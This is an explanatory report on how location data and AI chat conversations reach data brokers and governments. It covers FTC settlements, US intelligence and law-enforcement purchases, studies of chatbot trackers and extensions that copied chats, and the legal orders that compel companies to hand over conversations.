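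Many makers of the listed apps told journalists they had never dealt with Gravy, which is plausible if a bidder collected the data. So an app's presence on the list doesn't prove that its maker sold anything. The breach also shows that a foreign service could get such data without posing as a customer, since one stolen key opened storage holding data from thousands of apps.

### What reporters did with free samples

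Brokers give away samples of location data to attract subscribers. Since 2024, the German news site netzpolitik.org and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk have used these samples to test what a stranger could learn from them, in a series called the Databroker Files. Partners in other countries have joined them, and the team now holds 13 billion location records, according to *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*. The team found some of its suppliers through Datarade, a Berlin marketplace that connects buyers with brokers.

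| Sample | Records | What the reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (2024) | 3.6 billion | Trails of people with access to US and NATO military sites |
| 137 countries (January 2025) | 380 million, from about 40,000 apps | A Grindr user in Norway who did not want anyone to find him |
| Belgium (2025) | 278 million | Phones inside the EU's institutions and NATO headquarters |

The German sample came from Datastream Group, a broker in Florida, according to Candid.Technology's *Large location data sold by brokers exposes US military secrets*. Reporters working with the magazine Wired could follow phones belonging to military and intelligence staff to barracks, classified installations and sites linked to nuclear weapons. The German data also showed visits to brothels, which an intelligence service could use to put pressure on someone.

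The Belgian sample covered only a few weeks. It contained about 2,000 location points from 264 phones in the European Commission's headquarters, 5,800 from 756 phones in the European Parliament and 9,600 from 543 phones at NATO headquarters. netzpolitik.org's *Targeting the EU* reports that journalists identified the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. The data showed one top Commission official's 20-minute drive to work, a fitness centre on the way and where the office was in the building. Two of the five confirmed that the data was right.

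Some of the phones in those buildings probably belonged to visitors, so the counts are not counts of staff. Brokers also inflate their samples, for example by attaching invented identifiers to real locations, so the 2.6 million identifiers in the Belgian data may represent fewer phones. The data can also be sparse. Shubham Kaushik, who works for a digital rights group in Brussels, gave the team her identifier, and it appeared in the sample only once. But a few reporters found the five addresses using only a free sample, and a paying customer would get a constant supply of data. Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo used just two weeks of free data to find out where a colleague had been, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026).

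Evidence that hostile states use the data is weaker. A spokesperson for Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that does research for the EU and NATO, told netzpolitik.org that it seemed "only logical" for China and Russia to acquire it, but that is a judgement about motive. US military officials have since received reports that adversaries used commercially available location data to target American forces in war zones, according to *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026). Such reports may be right even if they don't show who bought the data or which attack it helped. Troops remained exposed even after turning off ad tracking, although government-issued devices were safe, according to *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, September 2026).

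### The consent defence and the FTC's orders

Brokers defend the trade by saying that users agreed to it, and they have some grounds for this. An app needs the user's permission to read a phone's precise location, and X-Mode's contracts required app makers to obtain any consent the law demanded. X-Mode also said it audited the app makers. Its privacy policy and those of some of the apps mentioned security, anti-crime and law enforcement among the possible uses.

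The FTC said people had agreed to a narrower use of their data. X-Mode gave app makers a model notice that mentioned personalised adverts and location-based analytics but left out government contractors. It tracked the wording that apps used and knew that some notices were inadequate, but kept using the data. Between June 2018 and July 2020 it also sold data from many Android users who had opted out of personalised adverts. Android still gave apps the advertising identifier after an opt-out in those years, with a flag recording the user's choice, so the setting worked only if the companies receiving the data respected it.

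Mobilewalla typically checked only three to five of each supplier's apps, and only once, though some suppliers got data from thousands of apps. When a potential client asked for specific consent from American users, an employee wrote that the deal was dead.

European regulators reject the defence on broader grounds. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people must know who will receive their data and why, and companies may use the data only for the purpose they collected it for. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, considers the trade incompatible with both rules. Her view seems right, since people who let a weather app use their location cannot know who will buy the data two resales later.

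In the United States, the FTC has acted against brokers one at a time. It sued Kochava in August 2022 and announced a settlement with X-Mode in January 2024, which it made final that April. X-Mode neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars it from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and shelters. X-Mode must also:

- delete its old location data, unless it has consent or makes the data anonymous or non-sensitive
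- check that its suppliers obtain consent, and stop using data for which they have none
- stop customers from using the data to find out where someone lives
- plant marked records in the data to detect customers who resell it, which the FTC said at least two had done in breach of their contracts.

The FTC's order against another broker, InMarket, bans it from selling or licensing any location data, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Proposed Consent Orders Related to Location Data*. In January 2025, the month of the Gravy breach, the FTC (2025) finalised an order against Gravy and Venntel that covers sensitive data, including visits to health facilities and places of worship.

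Each settlement binds only the companies that signed it. In Germany, netzpolitik.org received its first sample through the marketplace Datarade. Its *Databroker Files* reported that Datarade was still hosting sellers of location data a year later.

The X-Mode order's definition of location data also excludes data collected outside the United States that federal agencies use for national security, and the order's list of sensitive places covers only places within the country. If X-Mode's successor recorded the movements of a Muslim Pro user in Jakarta and a contractor passed that data to the US military, the order's restrictions on location data would not apply.

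## Which governments buy personal data, and on what legal ground?

US agencies have been buying phone locations and internet records from brokers since at least 2018, mostly without seeking a judge's approval. The government calls such data commercially available information, meaning data that anyone, including an agency, can buy. Outsiders know about the purchases mainly from one inspector general's audit, a few letters to Congress and some testimony, much of it in answer to Senator Ron Wyden. These sources often leave out the sellers' names.

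### What US agencies have bought

| Agency | Data | When | Seller | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security (border agency, immigration enforcement, Secret Service) | Phone locations | Nine contracts in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 | Venntel supplied the border agency; others unnamed | Inspector general's audit, September 2023 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Phone locations worldwide | By January 2021 | Unnamed, through another agency | DIA paper for Congress, 15 January 2021 |
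| National Security Agency (NSA) | Records of internet connections | By March 2021 | Unnamed | NSA letter to Wyden, 11 December 2023 |
| FBI | Phone locations from internet advertising | Before March 2023, and apparently again by 2026 | Unnamed | Directors' testimony, March 2023 and March 2026 |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Phone locations from apps and advertising | Until June 2026 | Penlink | Director's testimony, May 2026 |

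The inspector general found that all three Homeland Security agencies had broken the department's own privacy policies (Villegas Bravo, 2024, *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections*). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no approved privacy assessment for the data, and at first it refused to stop using the data while it lacked one, according to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*.

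US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) says it has stopped collecting new location data from vendors but kept using the data it already had, according to AI Analytics' *SpyLedger procurement and oversight* (2026). Some of that data came from the SDKs and ad auctions that supply the commercial data trade. In a pilot from 2019 to 2021, CBP bought data from one broker directly and through two commercial platforms, according to an internal document described in *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface.

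In September 2025, ICE signed a $2.28 million order with the surveillance company Penlink for two products, Cobweb and Tangles. Tangles analyses social media and the dark web, and Penlink also sells an add-on, Webloc, that maps phones using advertising data. The order doesn't mention Webloc, so it isn't evidence that ICE bought phone locations that way, though the Associated Press lists ICE among Webloc's users. In January 2026, Homeland Security asked companies how advertising data might help with deportations and law enforcement. Its inspector general had recommended a department-wide policy on location data, and an official tracker still listed it as open in September 2026.

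The most detailed account of how an agency used the data concerns ATF, which enforces gun laws. ATF ran more than 300 searches in Webloc without a warrant, over 200 of them tied to active cases, according to Wyden and the Republican congressman Michael Cloud, whose offices it had briefed. In a suspected arson case at a defence contractor's facility, a prosecutor and a judge both objected, and ATF then had to get a court order for mobile phone mast records. ATF dropped Webloc in June 2026, saying the tool "does not meet our needs", according to ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026).

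The DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told Congress in 2021 that it was paying another agency to buy smartphone location data. The seller didn't mark which points were American, so the DIA sorted those into a separate database. Staff could search it only with approval from the agency's lawyers, its oversight office and its senior leadership, which they had received five times in two and a half years, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*. These limits seem much tighter than ATF's, given its 300 searches, but the DIA imposed them on itself and could presumably relax them.

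The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, bought netflow data. A netflow record typically shows which two network addresses were connected, when, and how much data passed between them, but not the content. Such records could show that somebody's home connection reached a companion app's servers at 23:40 each night. KION reported that NSA director Paul Nakasone told Wyden the records covered traffic entirely within the United States as well as traffic with one end abroad. JURIST's *US senator releases letter alleging NSA buys personal data without warrant* (2024) reports that he called them "critical to protecting the US Defense Industrial Base", the companies that supply the military. He also said that the NSA does not buy location data from phones or cars known to be in the United States.

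Wyden needed almost three years to get this published. The Pentagon told him about the purchases in March 2021 and in May refused to release the information. It allowed publication only after he blocked the nomination of a new NSA director, according to Wyden (2024). The NSA's restraint on location data may not last. Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, complained that a later nominee, Joshua Rudd, would not commit to maintaining that restraint.

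### What the FBI director confirmed

In March 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray told the Senate that the bureau had once bought location data from internet advertising for a national security pilot project. He said the project was over and that the FBI now got such data through a court-authorised process. In November 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that the FBI did not buy continuous or real-time location data. This did not rule out buying records of phones' past locations.

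On 18 March 2026, Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, whether he would commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel said that the FBI "uses all tools" (FedScoop, 2026) and that "we do purchase commercially available information", which he said had produced valuable intelligence. The Washington Times (2026) took this to confirm that the bureau buys location data and to reverse what Wray had said.

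Patel was asked about location data but answered about commercially available information, which also includes things like property and credit records, and Biometric Update treats the point as unsettled. He didn't deny buying location data, though, and in June the Associated Press reported as fact that the FBI and Homeland Security continue to buy it. At the hearing where Patel spoke, the DIA's director, James Adams, would not say whether his agency was still buying Americans' location data, only that its purchases went through legal channels.

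### Why agencies say they need no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant for a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court made a large exception, known as the third-party doctrine, for information that people had already given to someone else, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dialled.

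In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone company's location records. Investigators had obtained 127 days of them in a criminal case (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). Because people carry their phones almost everywhere, the records were a detailed history of one man's movements. The court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get such records.

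The agencies' reasoning for buying similar data without a warrant has three steps:

1. In Carpenter, investigators obliged a phone company to hand over the records. A broker sells voluntarily.
2. Under the intelligence agencies' rules, anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase" is publicly available information, in the same class as a newspaper article or a television broadcast.
3. Agencies may collect publicly available information for an authorised purpose without going to a judge.

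The DIA told Congress that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official, wrote that he knew of no law or ruling requiring a court order for information equally available to foreign adversaries, companies and private individuals. The Carpenter majority said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. This limit helps the DIA and the NSA more than it helps ATF, which was investigating crimes.

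Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the intelligence committee, argued at the March 2026 hearing that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He compared this to the rule that police may search rubbish left at the kerb.

Wyden calls the purchases an "end-run around the Fourth Amendment". He argues that the government should not be able to buy from a broker what it would need a judge's approval to demand from a phone company. Carpenter gives this some support, because the court found that the man had a privacy interest in his movements even though the phone company already had his location records. That interest seems unlikely to disappear when the maker of a weather app sells the same information. Cotton's comparison is also weak, because people know when they have put their rubbish out, but few users of a prayer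 app know that its maker is selling their location.

The agencies can reply that the public could not buy the records in Carpenter, while the broker's records are openly sold, so nobody can reasonably expect them to stay private. But brokers can sell them openly partly because no general US law forbids it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which Patel cited, limits what phone and internet companies may give the government, but not what a broker may sell to it. Critics call this the data broker loophole, and Wyden and others have introduced a bill to close it.

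Moultrie's argument covers only data that is equally available to everyone. The intelligence community's data dictionary also counts information that companies provide exclusively to governments as commercially available, though a foreign adversary or a private citizen couldn't buy it. If an AI company let one agency read its users' chats under a private arrangement, the data would fall into this category.

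Wyden has also argued that selling the data is illegal. His 2024 letter relied on the FTC's case against X-Mode, which he read as requiring companies to get users' informed consent before selling their data to government contractors for national security. He knew of no company that told users about such sales, so he concluded that the whole industry was probably breaking the law and asked the Director of National Intelligence to stop agencies buying from it. But X-Mode settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's view. That makes Wyden's argument stronger as a reason for agencies to change their policy than as proof that they have broken the law.

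According to ABC News, the Supreme Court has never ruled on government purchases of personal data. Test cases are probably rare because people seldom find out that an agency has looked at their records unless it prosecutes them. The agencies' reasoning isn't specific to location data, so it would apply equally to conversation logs if a broker offered them on the open market.

### The intelligence community's own advisers

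The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 members of the US intelligence community. Its director at the time, Avril Haines, asked a panel of outside advisers to look at commercial data, and they delivered their report in January 2022 (ODNI, 2022). ODNI released a partly declassified version in June 2023, after pressure from Wyden and a records request from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023).

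The advisers did no legal analysis. They accepted that the agencies' rules allowed the purchases but argued that the reason for those rules no longer held. The rules restrict publicly available information only lightly because it used to mean newspapers and directories. The advisers wrote that it now includes material on nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained, "if at all", only by targeting a particular person for a stated reason. Such material could damage someone's reputation, emotional well-being or physical safety. For example, an agency could use phone locations to identify everyone who attended a protest. The advisers also pointed out that adversaries can buy the same data about American intelligence staff.

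The agencies did not know what data they had bought, and earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed, so the panel's first recommendation was to catalogue the purchases. It also called for common standards for buying and using the data, and more precise guidance on what counts as sensitive. The panel said it was "not sufficient as a matter of policy" to say that commercial data is public.

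The panel's definition covers free trials, such as the samples that brokers gave European reporters, but excludes stolen data sold on a black market. An agency would therefore need another legal basis to buy a stolen database of chats.

ODNI published a policy framework in May 2024. *ODNI Releases Policy Framework for Using Sensitive Public Information* (Cooper, 2024) described it as a set of general principles. A more formal policy replaced the framework that December. The new policy requires intelligence agencies to assess and approve purchases of sensitive data, protect what they buy, keep records of it, and report to Congress every year and to the public every two years. This meets much of what the panel asked for, but falls well short of Wyden's request that agencies buy only data that meets the FTC's standard of consent. Agencies approve the purchases themselves, without a judge.

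The first public report came out in September 2026 and included statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence community buys, along with some of the uses and spending, according to Sherman (2026), *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*. Agencies outside the intelligence community, such as ICE and ATF, did not have to publish such reports, and Sherman argues that Congress should require federal law enforcement to do so.

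### Buyers in other countries

Hungary is the clearest case in the European Union. At least three of its intelligence services have used Webloc since 2022, according to April 2026 findings by VSquare's investigative journalists and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. VSquare also reported that the services were trying to build their own similar system. El Salvador's national police is another Webloc customer. Austria's interior ministry bought Tangles but declined to say whether it can use Webloc.

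In Norway and the Netherlands, the evidence comes from official oversight bodies. Norway's intelligence oversight committee reported several times that the foreign intelligence service was buying metadata from companies, and concluded that this was unlawful under existing rules. The defence ministry has since said that it applies the same procedures to these purchases as to openly available information, which is close to the American position.

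The Dutch oversight body reported in 2024 that the country's intelligence services had acquired several bulk datasets. Most had tens of millions of entries, and most came from the internal systems of companies and institutions. Interface cites this as an example of data that can come from illegal leaks. An intelligence service can therefore buy a customer database that the company never meant to sell from whoever took it. The Dutch government announced improvements in March 2025, including on which legal basis applies to such data.

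France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, asked parliament in 2021 for legal authority to buy internet browsing data, but no such law has passed. Interface suspects that the DGSE has found other ways to get the data, but the request shows only that the agency wanted to buy it.

Supervision of these purchases is weak. When the think tank surveyed oversight practitioners from eleven democracies, all but one delegation said they were not told about new contracts with data sellers, and none had binding power to stop a contract. It also compared the intelligence laws of the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and Germany, and found that none had a coherent legal framework for bought data. So European services seem to buy data under general powers or on contested legal grounds.

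There is much less evidence about governments hostile to the West. Interface says foreign adversaries are already exploiting the data that European agencies buy, but the cases it describes are all from Europe and North America. An intelligence service could also bypass brokers by setting up a front company that takes part in ad auctions and keeps the bid requests. Registering is fairly easy, and a well-run front company would look like any other bidder.

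### What the Duke researchers bought

In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University (2023) examined what data brokers held on American service members and how easily, if at all, a foreign actor could get it. They approached US brokers and bought data from three of them, using one web domain ending in .org and another ending in .asia.

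Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reported that the records identified people by name, including serving troops, veterans and their families, and that the data on sale covered health, finances and religious practice. The Record reported that brokers also sold bulk data on people within particular military sites, such as Fort Bragg and Quantico. The Duke researchers could also have bought location and mental health data but chose not to.

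Brokers charged $0.12 to $0.32 per person for thousands of records on service members, and some advertised about $0.01 per person for much larger orders, according to The Washington Times (2023). Records on 10,000 service members would therefore cost $1,200 to $3,200 at the smaller-order prices.

The brokers checked buyers inconsistently. Some asked for a company name, and others asked for a sample of the marketing that the buyer planned to send but waived the requirement. The test used a .asia address as a crude stand-in for a foreign intelligence service. A real service would have better cover and more patience, so the test probably understates how easily one could buy the data.

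The study shows that a foreign intelligence service could have bought the data in 2023, but not that one did. The United States has since restricted sales of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and several other countries, though a front company based elsewhere might still be able to buy it.

If a bought list included email addresses or phone numbers, a service that also had conversation logs could go straight to those people's chats.

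## What do trackers in chat products send, and has chat text been sold?

Chat companies put other firms' code into their websites and apps, as the makers of prayer apps and games did. That code could send conversations to outsiders, just as it sent location coordinates from those apps, and some conversations might then reach a broker. Software on the user's own computer can also copy the text, and a company that holds conversations can sell them.

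### What twenty chatbots sent

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI. They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent until the answer was complete. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the conversation's title and web address, and the account holder's name and email address, including encoded versions of each.

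- Seventeen chatbots sent data to at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, though Gemini sent data to Google's own analytics service.
- Fifteen sent outside companies the conversation's web address or identifier.
- Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service.

Session replay lets a website's owner watch a visit again to see where people get stuck. The replay code copies the page as it changes and sends the copy to the replay company. On a chatbot's page, the copy includes the conversation. On the three sites, it also included the user's name and email address, because the pages displayed them. Microsoft's Copilot uses Clarity too, but there the researchers found only message identifiers and the order of the messages. Site owners can prevent this leak by setting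 replay tools to mask text.

Advertising and analytics code also collects page titles by default, and some chatbots put the user's prompt, or a word from it, in the title shown on the browser tab. Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, put the whole prompt in the title, which went to Google's advertising services. Including the three with session replay, at least four of the 20 chatbots therefore sent the prompt to an outside company. Claude's titles went to Intercom, which supplies the customer-support window on its site.

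A conversation's web address usually reveals nothing by itself, but if the user has made the conversation public to share it, anyone with the address may be able to read it. SeaArt sent its conversation identifiers to 12 destinations, including Facebook, TikTok and the Russian company Yandex.

Some sites also sent data that identifies the user. Character.AI passed users' email addresses to two companies that help it find faults and test features. Perplexity sent an advertising firm a hash of the user's email address, which is a code computed from the address. The same address always produces the same code, so a company that receives it from many websites can recognise the person on all of them.

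Seven of the 20 offered private chats, which stopped nearly all of this. Private chats still connected to a few outside companies, but the researchers found no conversation content or identity data going to them.

The team tested only websites in Chrome, which does not block trackers by default as Safari and Firefox do. They sent one message to each chatbot and did not study phone apps or what the recipients did with the data. For the purchase route, the most important gap is what the recipients did with the data. Microsoft Clarity, one of the recipients, works for the website's owner, and nothing in the study suggests that it sells what it receives.

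In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) examined nine assistants on the web and on phones, and found that several sent titles, prompts or screenshots to trackers, often with lasting identifiers for the user. Some services also let anyone with a conversation's link open it, so a tracking company that received the link could read the whole exchange. Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity were among the services that passed on links, titles or prompts.

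*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active and that pages shared from Grok sent TikTok a screenshot. The researchers notified the companies and data protection authorities of their findings, and Spain's authority asked for an EU-level review.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covered the websites of 42 chatbots, some specialising in health, law or education. Half of the sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words.

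### What companion apps collect

Brigham and colleagues counted 489 companion apps and examined 30 of them closely: the ten with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remainder. In December 2025 one researcher signed up to each app, sent its character up to nine scripted messages, including "im depressed", and then tried to delete the account. The team also read the apps' privacy policies and the declarations that app makers file with Apple's and Google's stores.

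The researchers found privacy policies for 27 of the apps. In 19, the makers said they collect users' interactions with the characters, and the others may do so under broad terms such as "personal information". Nine said they would train AI models on users' content, and 14 used vague wording such as "improving our services". Only Grok's policies gave users a way to refuse training and still use the app.

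The apps also ask for personal details directly. Seven asked about romantic or sexual interests, and one offered "secret affair" as an option. Linky AI gave users in-app currency for photos and for their height, weight and occupation. PolyBuzz offered users a large discount on its currency for linking a credit card. It also asked for their location, which its makers said would help train their AI. Eleven makers, including those of Tolan, who describe its characters as friends, warned users in their policies against typing personal information, or against doing so without agreeing to its processing.

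The makers declared sharing the device's identifier more often than any other data, for nine apps in each store. If this is the advertising identifier, it could link a person's use of a companion app to the location records that brokers hold. Three makers also declared that they do not encrypt data in transit to their servers.

Brigham and colleagues recorded what the apps showed and what their makers declared, but did not capture network traffic. The declarations are also unreliable, since only one of the apps that asked about sexual orientation or interests had declared that it collects "sensitive info". Their work therefore shows how much these companies could pass on, but not whether any chat text has reached a broker.

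### Extensions that copied conversations

The best-documented transfer of chat text to a broker happened through browser extensions and didn't depend on the chat companies. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users on Chrome, was copying its users' conversations with AI assistants. Koi found the same code in seven related extensions for Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, including ad blockers. Together, the eight had more than eight million users. Nearly all the extensions had a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft.

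An extension is a small program that a user adds to a browser. When someone opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of seven other assistants, Urban's extension inserted its own code into the page. This code read everything that passed between the page and the assistant's server, and sent the prompts and answers, with their times, to Urban VPN's servers. Encryption in transit did not prevent this, because the code ran inside the browser, where the text is readable.

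Urban VPN added this function on 9 July 2025 in an update that browsers installed automatically. The function worked even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

Urban VPN's operator belongs to the data broker BiScience, according to The Hacker News (2025). Koi's report includes no reply from either company, but Urban VPN had disclosed some of the monitoring to users. Its consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" and presented the monitoring as protection. Deep in its privacy policy, the company said it would collect prompts and answers, and that "we also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes". But people who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent screen, and the Chrome store listing declared that users' data was not sold to third parties outside approved uses.

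Koi says the conversations were sold. The privacy policy supports a slightly narrower claim, that BiScience received the raw data and shared "insights" from it with business partners. Those insights might be charts of the brands people ask about, or the text itself. Koi does not name any customers. Within days of Koi's report, Urban's extensions had apparently disappeared from Chrome's store, but the Edge versions were still available, according to Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy*.

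In January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Secure Annex had found two well-known browser extensions collecting AI conversations. One was from the web analytics firm Similarweb and had a million users. The other was Stayfocusd, from Similarweb's competitor Sensor Tower, with 600,000 users. Similarweb had introduced the monitoring in May 2025 and added an explicit notice about it on 1 January 2026. The same article described two plainly malicious extensions that stole chats.

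In August, researchers exposed two more extensions, installed by about 90,000 people, that posed as ad blockers and recorded conversations on eight AI platforms, according to Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026).

### Conversations for sale

Other sellers offer the chat text itself. Lee Dryburgh, an AI specialist, searched a commercial platform that helps companies get their brands into chatbots' answers. SC Media reported that his 205 searches returned about 490 different prompts from at least 435 users, in 20 sensitive categories. The database replaced users' names with codes but kept their conversations in full. The conversations often included names, birth dates, medical details and immigration status. Dryburgh found that healthcare workers had pasted in real patients' data. Customers can search the database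 automatically through a software interface.

The market research company MFour openly sells complete ChatGPT conversations from people who have agreed to share them for payment. Its sales page, *ChatGPT Conversation Data*, offers daily delivery of the raw data. MFour collected more than two million conversations between November 2025 and early 2026, averaging about 13 messages each. It also claims that most of the AI conversation data on the market was gathered without permission. MFour has an interest in saying this about its competitors, but the claim does suggest that it has several.

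MFour replaces names, places and other identifying details with labels before delivery, so a customer might see "Does <ORG> ship to <LOCATION>?". This gives limited protection, because a model can often infer where a writer lives even without such details. MFour also links each conversation, through a panel member's number, to that person's age, sex, income and records of location, app use and purchases. If the location records are precise, they would show where the person lives.

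A company's stored conversations can also be sold when it fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and on 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. If the court approves the sale, the buyer will get adult users' chat histories, according to *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026). Bradbury also quotes a US Justice Department filing about what Character.AI's chatbots had told users, including one chatbot's description of itself as "a safe, confidential space".

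Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to an earlier version of the deal, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. That version would have let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policies and resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The company denied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it was selling to a data buyer, and said that the new owner would keep the service running and that minors' accounts were excluded. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

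The bidder was formed only the day before Character.AI chose it to open the auction, and Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made disclosure a condition of going ahead, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Nothing suggests a link to any government. But an intelligence service could also bid through a new shell company, and a smaller app's bankruptcy would probably attract less scrutiny.

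### Adverts inside assistants

ChatGPT and Copilot now carry adverts, which gives their owners a reason to connect conversations with what users do elsewhere. OpenAI gives advertisers a tracking pixel, a small piece of code for their websites, so they can learn whether people who saw an advert went on to buy. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, tested the pixel on a phone. ChatGPT stores an identifier tied to the user's account in the browser. When the user later visits an advertiser's website, the pixel sends OpenAI this identifier with details of the page, such as the product on display. Buchodi had seen 936 of these pixels across 1,029 web addresses. The identifier was marked as having the user's consent to analytics, so refusing consent might prevent the tracking.

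When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and not to sell them users' data. The pixel is consistent with that promise because it brings data into OpenAI. But anyone who obtained the account's records, by legal order or theft, could learn about the user's shopping and reading as well as their chats.

Advertisers can still learn what people have probably been discussing if an advert appears only beside chats on a particular subject, and their websites can record the IP address of anyone who clicks on it. A foreign intelligence service could use a front company to advertise legal help for people about to lose their security clearances and see who responds, though it would not see what they had typed. MFour sells more detailed data, since it records which adverts its panel members see in ChatGPT and the prompt that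 triggered each one.

Governments would be able to buy much more information about chats if assistants sold their ad slots through open auctions. Bidders would want a description of the conversation before naming a price, and the losing bidders would receive it too. OpenAI ran a pilot with the advertising company Criteo in early 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Oliveira and colleagues, so outside advertising firms are already involved to some extent.

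### Has a government bought chat text?

There is no documented case of a government buying chat text. The audit, letters and testimony that exposed US purchases of location data describe no such deal, and the published accounts of Urban VPN, MFour and the database that Dryburgh searched name no government customer. The closest evidence comes from California's register of data brokers, which shows that governments have bought personal information but not that they have bought conversations. In March 2026 the state disclosed that some of the more than 500 registered brokers had sold personal information to foreign adversaries and to the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026).

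The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no government has bought chat text. The earliest collection described here began in May 2025, and Wyden needed almost three years to make public the NSA's purchases of internet records.

A better reason for doubt is that the data would be of limited use. The number of people with Urban's extensions, eight million, is less than 1% of the number who use OpenAI's products each week, and the extensions copied only what people typed in a browser. An intelligence service could search the data for people worth approaching, but it probably wouldn't find a particular person. The woman with the companion app on her phone would appear in the data only if she had also used an assistant in a browser with one of these extensions. A service that wanted her conversations would have a better chance of getting them from the company that stores them.

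## When can a government order a company to hand over conversations?

Nearly every government can order a company on its territory to hand over stored data. Countries differ mainly in who has to approve the order, whether it covers the text of conversations, and whether the user is told.

### The American orders

American police mostly rely on the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which Congress passed in 1986 with early email in mind. The SCA treats the content of a communication, such as a prompt or an answer, separately from records about it, such as the customer's name. Intelligence agencies mostly use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which set up a court that meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

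| Order | Who approves it | What a chat company must hand over | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or agency, usually without a judge | Name, contact and payment details, session times, IP addresses | Often, unless a gag order forbids it |
| Court order under the SCA | A judge, on specific facts showing that the records matter to a case | Other account records | Often, unless a gag order forbids it |
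| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Conversations as well as records | Often, unless a gag order forbids it |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Limited information about who the user is | Rarely, because the FBI can impose secrecy |
| Individual FISA order | A FISA judge, on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Conversations and records | Almost never |
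| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under procedures the FISA court approves yearly | Conversations and records of foreigners abroad | Almost never |

Whether users find out about police requests depends partly on the company. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to tell users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or telling them would be dangerous. If a gag order prevents notice, it tells them when the order expires. It releases conversations to American police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes Grok, has a looser policy that mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

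Police can also ask a company to preserve an account's data while they seek an order. OpenAI will hold it for 90 days and then for another 90. Deleting a conversation after such a request arrives does not stop the company from keeping it. Christakis points out that these requests also override the temporary-chat settings that users rely on.

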